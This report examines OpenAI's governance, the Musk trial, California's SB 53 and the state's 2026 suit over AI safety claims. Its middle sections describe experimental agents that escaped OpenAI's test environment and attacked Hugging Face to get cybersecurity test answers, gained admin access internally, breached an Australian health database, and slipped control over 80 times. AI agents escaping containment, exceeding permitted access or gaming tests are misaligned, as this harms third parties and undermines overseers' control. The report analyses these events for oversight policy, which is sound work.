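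| Witness | What they said about candour | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | He had believed that Altman showed a pattern of lying | He relied heavily on Murati; he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which could have softened his evidence |
| Murati | Altman was "not always" candid with her, and told different people opposite things | She runs another AI company |
| Toner | She had little trust in Altman | She was defending a decision she had made |
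| McCauley | The directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" | She was defending the same decision |
| Altman | He believes he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" | He was a defendant |

McCauley named three groups of concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She also said the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Like much of the evidence against him, her account was partly secondhand.

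Molo began his cross-examination on 12 May 2026 by asking Altman if he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so. He admitted that he had occasionally lied and agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Asked about the directors' statement that he had not been consistently candid, he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility.

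General questions like these reveal little, because nearly everyone has lied occasionally and both honest and dishonest executives will say they are trustworthy. OpenAI's lawyer learned more from Sutskever by asking who had told him each particular claim and whether he had checked it. The directors could have asked him the same things in 2023, before they relied on the memo.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about what a nonprofit's board should accept. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and Molo asked him to assume that Musk's version of events was true, so his testimony was not evidence that the events had happened. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that it did not need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. His reasoning is sound regardless of who paid him, since a board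 that excuses a false safety report because the model proved safe will have no warning when a model is dangerous.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had been honest with the directors. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman was honest, because the claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

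### What OpenAI's directors can demand now

In May 2024, OpenAI made its first attempt to strengthen safety oversight by creating a Safety and Security Committee, but Altman was one of its leaders, alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Altman was not among the members it listed.

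The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it. The main ones for a director who doubts an executive's word are these:

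- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require the company to take precautions or stop a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receive its papers.
- When they decide safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
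- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not also directors of the company.

The committee can stop a single release, a less drastic option that the directors lacked in 2023. If an executive's account of a safety test does not match the records, the committee can hold back the model until someone explains the difference. It does not have to prove that the executive lied or find a new chief executive.

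The two boards still overlap heavily. Taylor chairs both, and the commitments allow most directors to serve on both. A director who does may vote for a launch at the company and then have to oversee it for the Foundation, having heard the same presentation from the same executives. The overlap helps the Foundation in one way, because shared directors hear the company's plans first-hand at its meetings. But it also makes the few directors who serve only on the Foundation's board more important, since they have no launch decision of their own to defend. Altman also remains on the board that chooses the chief executive, as Molo pointed out at the trial.

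In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second separate director that the commitments required. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He keeps a government advisory post but will take no part there in OpenAI matters or in evaluating any company's models.

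According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), Christiano has warned that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A safety researcher with those views is well placed to notice when a company has dropped a test or set an easy pass mark. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with a financial expert on the board restated their accounts less often, which suggests that relevant expertise may help, though nobody has shown the same for safety. Christiano's past work at OpenAI might make him more sympathetic to its staff, but it also means he knows some of the people to ask.

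These powers would have worked better in some of the earlier episodes than in others. A committee that approves releases itself would know whether GPT-4's enhancements had passed without relying on the chief executive. It would have had more trouble with the test in India, because it could not have stopped a release it did not know about. The committee could ask the engineers who grant access to new models for a complete list of where each one is running, including at partners such as Microsoft, and compare the list with its own approvals every month.

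The directors of 2023 could inspect company records under Delaware law and had enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, but they lacked a reliable supply of information from the staff below him. In March 2024, OpenAI announced reforms alongside the WilmerHale findings, including an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could help, although OpenAI's exit agreements at the time discouraged departing staff from criticising the company. Directors would still need to check any tip with someone other than the person who sent it.

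Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. This makes it easier for the board to resist investors like those who pressed for Altman's return, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees are further from the company's daily work than the directors are, and would have to learn what its safety tests found from the directors they appoint, from employees or from outside testers.

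## California's law on false safety statements and its suit against OpenAI

Directors can hold back a model or replace a chief executive, but the public depends on regulators to act when an AI company's safety claims are false. California's SB 53 has banned certain false safety claims since January 2026. In November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how safely it tests its models. No court has ruled on the allegations.

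### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is considered "large" and has extra duties.

California law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks, which are their published accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks.

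According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. A false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice would probably fall outside the first ban.

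Neither ban covers a statement that the company made in good faith if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. In the safety review example, the chief executive who repeated results from the wrong version of the model would probably be exempt if the head of testing had sent them and nothing looked odd. One who announced a pass without opening the review might sincerely have expected good news, but the announcement would hardly be reasonable. SB 53 can therefore apply to careless statements as well as deceptive ones.

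The bans in California's law cover misleading statements, even ones that are literally true, but a company that makes no statement cannot break either ban. The bans apply to statements by the developer and do not mention what its executives tell one another, so they probably do not protect a board from its own chief executive.

### What a company must publish or report

SB 53 deals with omissions by listing what a company has to disclose. The table gives the main duties.

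| What | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results (large developers) | The public | By the time a new or substantially modified model is released |
| Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models (large developers) | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
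| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
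2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

An incident report can be very short. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

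Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure. They also limited some kinds of critical incident to those that actually cause harm, added the good-faith exception, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

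According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer can face that penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement or does not follow its own framework. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the maximum penalty for one violation about every ten and a half minutes, and would take in the original $10 million in less than two hours. Several violations would cost more, and a finding that a company misled people about safety could lose it customers. But the fine alone gives a company of this size little reason to check its claims carefully.

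### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

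OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 apparently did not require it to. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of critical incident. The fourth comes closest, because the agents bypassed controls that should have kept them off the internet. But to qualify, they would also have had to deceive OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company can therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report it to California, as long as nobody is injured and the agents get out by exploiting a technical weakness rather than by deception.

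The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but not heavily. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but not an agent that broke into only OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger rules on internal security. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law, which it had originally opposed.

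In a report on the incident published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and described plans for more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. According to Xinhua, OpenAI also said that the incident had not affected customer data, whereas Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements are true if OpenAI meant its own customers. Whether a reader would understand that depends on the exact wording, so a regulator should work from the original document, not a summary.

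### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety rules but requires it to follow them. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and the tier would determine which precautions to take.

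The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compared the framework with OpenAI's reports on its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the reports assigned any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). With four dangers and three releases, 12 tiers were missing. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did.

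OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published test results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had given Astra the older policy's highest rating, "critical", for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

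This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because readers could see that OpenAI had assessed the danger and what it found. It is a weaker answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned a tier for loss of control without publishing it, but a large developer must publish summaries and results of the assessments it conducts under its framework. OpenAI therefore seems either to have left the result out of its reports or to have departed from its framework by not doing the assessment. Its best defence is probably that its older tests satisfy the new framework, and a court would have to compare the two documents to decide.

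Failing to follow a framework is a violation whatever the motive, so the Midas Project did not have to guess what anyone at OpenAI believed. Intent would matter more if the state treated OpenAI's assurance of compliance as a false statement, because OpenAI could then argue that it had made the assurance in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

A watchdog had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI disputed that one too (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Complaints like these are possible only when a company's framework is specific enough to check. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise merely to "consider" loss of control, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less.

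### From subpoena to lawsuit

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls.

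The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of giving false reassurance about its testing. The table lists the main assurances, as the state describes them, alongside the related allegations.

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tests models in secure environments, strong enough to stop them from breaking out | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, and agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI |
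| It monitors its models robustly and keeps experiments under constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack from its victim |
| It uses appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI left out or removed protections during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |

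The claim in the second row looks like the strongest part of the case. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, it is hard to see how hundreds of agents could have attacked another company for two and a half days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. The state relies on OpenAI's own account of when it found out, so it did not need a whistleblower for this claim.

The first row is weaker on its own, because OpenAI may have believed until July that its test environment was secure. The state's phrase "ignored or missed" also leaves open whether staff knew the assurances were doubtful. Staff who saw the warning signs and carried on would have known, but those who missed them could have believed the assurances. To tell which happened, the state would need dated alerts and messages to compare with the dates of the public statements.

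In the third row, a lot depends on what OpenAI promised. Testers often have a good reason to remove safeguards, which is to find out what a model can do without them. That practice would contradict a claim that every model always has safeguards, but not a claim that OpenAI adds them before release.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua. This gap alone does not show that OpenAI misled anyone, because some incidents may have been trivial and details of others might help attackers. It would be misleading if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full list, or had described its record in terms that the unpublished incidents contradict. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as losing control, since the phrase could cover anything from an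 agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into another company's servers.

### The laws in the case

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" can include breaking another statute, so a violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under that law. The nuisance statute concerns interference with rights a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

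These older laws suit the case in some ways. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect each false statement to catastrophic risk or to OpenAI's framework, but the Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. Under that law, a court can also order a business to stop a practice that is likely to deceive the public, even without proof that the business knew its claims were false, as the California Supreme Court explained in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). If the state wins on that basis, the judgment will not show that anyone at OpenAI lied.

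The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, much less than SB 53's maximum. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, it could award at most $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits it obtained improperly. The most important request may be for a court order to end the alleged practices and remove the danger, because that could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

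OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI takes such incidents seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Some evidence supports the first point. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. Four nonprofits have sued both companies, along with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, over the dangers of their models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If the whole industry has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI's failure is weaker evidence of unusual carelessness. But that would not make OpenAI's assurances true, and a company that knew the problem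 was common had more reason not to promise that its test environments were secure.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The California Attorney General alleges that the company "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI might have had good reasons for some of the redactions, such as protecting trade secrets or security flaws it had not yet fixed. A judge could settle much of this by comparing what the state asked for with what OpenAI handed over. Even if OpenAI did hold documents back, openly withholding them differs from giving false answers.

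### How the facts came out

| Fact | Who revealed it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The victim told OpenAI, which later made a public statement |
| The agents accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face | Its own investigation |
| OpenAI's models compromised its research infrastructure | OpenAI | Its public report in August |
| Three releases had no risk tiers | The Midas Project | A comparison of public documents |
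| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI | An admission to the attorney general's office |
| An agent got into an Australian government health database | Journalists | News reports on 23 September |

No public account attributes any of these facts to an SB 53 incident report, though such reports are confidential. The subpoena also seems to have revealed little, since the state describes OpenAI's answers as mostly public material. The figure of more than 80 may therefore have come up elsewhere in the investigation, but OpenAI might not have given it to a regulator who had no power to demand documents.

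The Hugging Face attack came to light because the victim had its own records of the break-in, on computers that OpenAI does not control. Victims rarely expose corporate scandals, and clients exposed few of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. If a company quietly dropped an alarming biology test, there would be no victim to notice and probably no public document for comparison. Regulators would have to hear of it from an employee (SB 53 protects some who come forward) or find it in the company's records.

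A regulator could withhold a victim's records, as in the interview technique described earlier, until the company has said when the attack began, which systems it reached and when staff first noticed it. If the company's account is accurate, it deserves more trust about incidents that no outsider witnessed.

### Why a late report is not a false one

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to the magazine Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

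A delay of three months sounds like concealment, but those two dates cannot establish it. They fit several possibilities:

- OpenAI's staff did not notice the breach until September. The company's monitoring would have failed, but its executives could not have disclosed something they did not know. A claim in the meantime that they monitored agents closely might still have been false.
- Staff noticed in June and investigated all summer before telling anyone. Their silence would be a lack of candour if they already knew enough to warn the Australian government, which could have looked for damage and closed the gap.
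- Staff noticed in June, and in August the company announced that its agents had breached no government systems. Only in this hypothetical case would there be a false statement.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report in any of these cases. The breach does not seem to have injured anyone, and a report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Australia. Even for a serious incident, the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers it. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore has more time to report than one that monitors them well, and a company that doesn't monitor them may never have to report.

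A regulator could ask for three dates for every incident: when it happened, when anyone at the company first noticed, and when the company told the people affected. A long gap between the first two points to weak monitoring. If the gap between the second and third is long, whoever decided to wait should explain why. Computer logs can usually establish the first date. The second is easier to get wrong or fudge, so investigators should check it against automatic alerts and staff messages. If 80 incidents all had long first gaps and short second ones, the company would need better engineering more than greater candor from its executives.

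### Rules elsewhere, and how long proof can take

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could sue large developers for false statements or for failing to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

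The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, whether on purpose or through negligence. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The rule applies only to what a company tells the Commission, not what it tells the public, but it covers omissions that California's ban on false statements does not. If the Commission asked for a list of all incidents and received 27 out of 80, it would have grounds for a fine.

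A misleading statement can take years to prove, however large the maximum penalty. In March 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found Elon Musk liable for misleading Twitter's shareholders with two tweets in May 2022, while he was buying the company. The jury rejected their broader claim that he had schemed to defraud them, and his lawyers said they would appeal. Under federal securities law, the shareholders had to prove that the tweets were false or misleading about something material, that Musk knew this or was reckless about it, and that the tweets had caused them to lose money.

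That took nearly four years, even though the words and dates had been public from the start. Bonta's office may not need to prove what OpenAI's executives knew, which should make its case simpler, but much of the evidence is inside the company. If a dispute over OpenAI's statements from July 2026 took as long, it would end in the spring of 2030. OpenAI made three major releases between June and September 2026 alone. Someone has to check a safety claim before a model's release for the findings to affect the decision to release it.

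## What AI company employees can report

Employees who test a model can check a safety claim before release, and they often know first whether it is true. In the safety review example, an outsider who got access to the model in May could show that its safeguards fail. But that would not show whether the March review took place, since a company could record a pass for a test nobody ran, or what the testers wrote before a manager cut their ten pages to one line in the board book. It also would not show what anyone had told the chief executive, which is needed to tell deception from an honest mistake.

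Employees can supply all of this if they are willing to speak. They exposed more of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than any other group outside management and the board. But for about five years, people leaving OpenAI stood to lose a lot of money if they spoke.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox described an agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Futurism quotes Vox as calling its terms on confidentiality and criticism of the company "extremely restrictive". The ban on criticism had no end date, and employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay.

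Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that he put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing.

Vox then obtained the documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their shares, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the shares and instead warned that it might exclude the person from future sales. This threat was serious because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

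Some people who signed the non-disparagement agreement did not take it literally. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one of them recalls thinking that a strict reading was too absurd to be what OpenAI meant. Others may have been more cautious, and it is impossible to know how many warnings they withheld.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whom it had promised not to criticise in return. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated such a promise, and they may also know the most about what executives knew.

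### What Altman knew about them

The day after Vox's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Business Insider reports that Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his fault. The language had been standard in the exit papers since 2019.

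The documents made these statements harder to believe. According to Gizmodo, Altman, Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's former head of personnel, had reportedly signed papers containing the provisions. The table shows what each piece of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' equity, in April 2023 | He approved papers that let OpenAI cancel vested shares | Whether he read or understood those clauses |
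| Kwon and Yoon signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign or lose shares | They put their names to the threat itself | Whether either of them told Altman |
| Kwon said his team caught the problem about a month earlier | Some staff knew before Vox's report | Whether Altman heard about it that month |

Altman's "this" could refer to the clauses themselves or to his staff's use of them to pressure people. His signature is stronger evidence that he knew about the clauses than that he knew how his staff were using them. But a chief executive may sign a long legal document on a lawyer's advice without reading it all. Vox asked how the clauses got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

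An email in which a lawyer explained the clauses to Altman, or a message asking him what to do about a particular employee's shares, would be much better evidence. Vox published neither. OpenAI's directors could have searched for such messages and asked Kwon for the date he first raised the matter with Altman, but journalists had to rely on what former employees gave them.

Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity may well be true, but OpenAI would have had no need to take equity from employees whom the threat had persuaded to sign. He admitted in the same post that the provision existed, so he was not using the statement to hide it. The directors had grounds to act without settling what he knew, because he said himself that he should have known. They could have required him to show them every standard agreement that limits what employees may say.

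### The 2024 open letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made four requests of AI companies. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws cover illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

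| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay | OpenAI had dropped its standard ban in May 2024, shortly before the letter |
| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but not one that leads to an outside body |
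| Let staff raise risks in public if they protect trade secrets | SB 53's protections do not extend to public statements |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | SB 53 does not require this either |

The signatories offered few examples. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's press interview at the time, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories may have offered so little because of their confidentiality agreements, or because they had nothing worse to report.

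Later that month, Microsoft reversed its denial and confirmed to *The New York Times* that it had used Bing for the unapproved test in India that OpenAI's directors had complained of not hearing about. Kokotajlo's claim was vague and partly second-hand, but it was closer to the truth than Microsoft's denial.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it. The table combines the law's text, published by the California Legislature, with California's general whistleblower law, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

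| What the employee reports | Covered employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| A breach of SB 53, such as a false safety statement | Protected | Protected |
| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, where the company has broken no law | Protected | Not protected |

A covered employee can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Other employees can report breaches of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with that power.

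In the example, the testers who got past the safeguards in April are almost certainly covered employees. If the company published a summary saying that the safeguards had held, they could report the summary to the attorney general as a false statement. If the chief executive failed to tell the board, that would probably not violate SB 53, so to report it the testers would need reasonable cause to think that the flaw created a danger of catastrophe. They might have such cause if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they would be making a difficult legal judgement with their jobs at stake.

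Large developers must also let covered employees report such concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. These rules give directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive, but the information may arrive too late. For example, a company could receive a report about a model in late April, have its board vote on the launch in May, and lawfully wait until July to show the board the report. A board can prevent this delay by requiring the company to send it reports about unreleased models immediately.

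An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists damages, court orders and legal costs among the remedies. The employee must show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also grant temporary relief early in the case, and must consider whether the company's action would deter other employees from speaking up.

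According to LawAI, the state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. That is about 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

### Who is left out

According to the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill removed contractors from these protections. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses. Outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection either.

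The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many dangers. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out would not count however much damage it did. Employees may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation case if the company identified them.

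Reporting a danger does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised reports on what whistleblowers have disclosed (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

Sayidali and colleagues write that no federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn of dangers. The federal law that protects warnings of "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees, and laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend the protection for warnings of danger to employees of AI companies. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence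 bill. Both were still proposals in August. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further than California's law. It covers contractors and relatives who suffer retaliation, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go to the press, for example after the authorities have failed to act. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of that act, but the directive would probably do little to protect a tester employed in San Francisco.

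### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

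The researchers disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had dealt with METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

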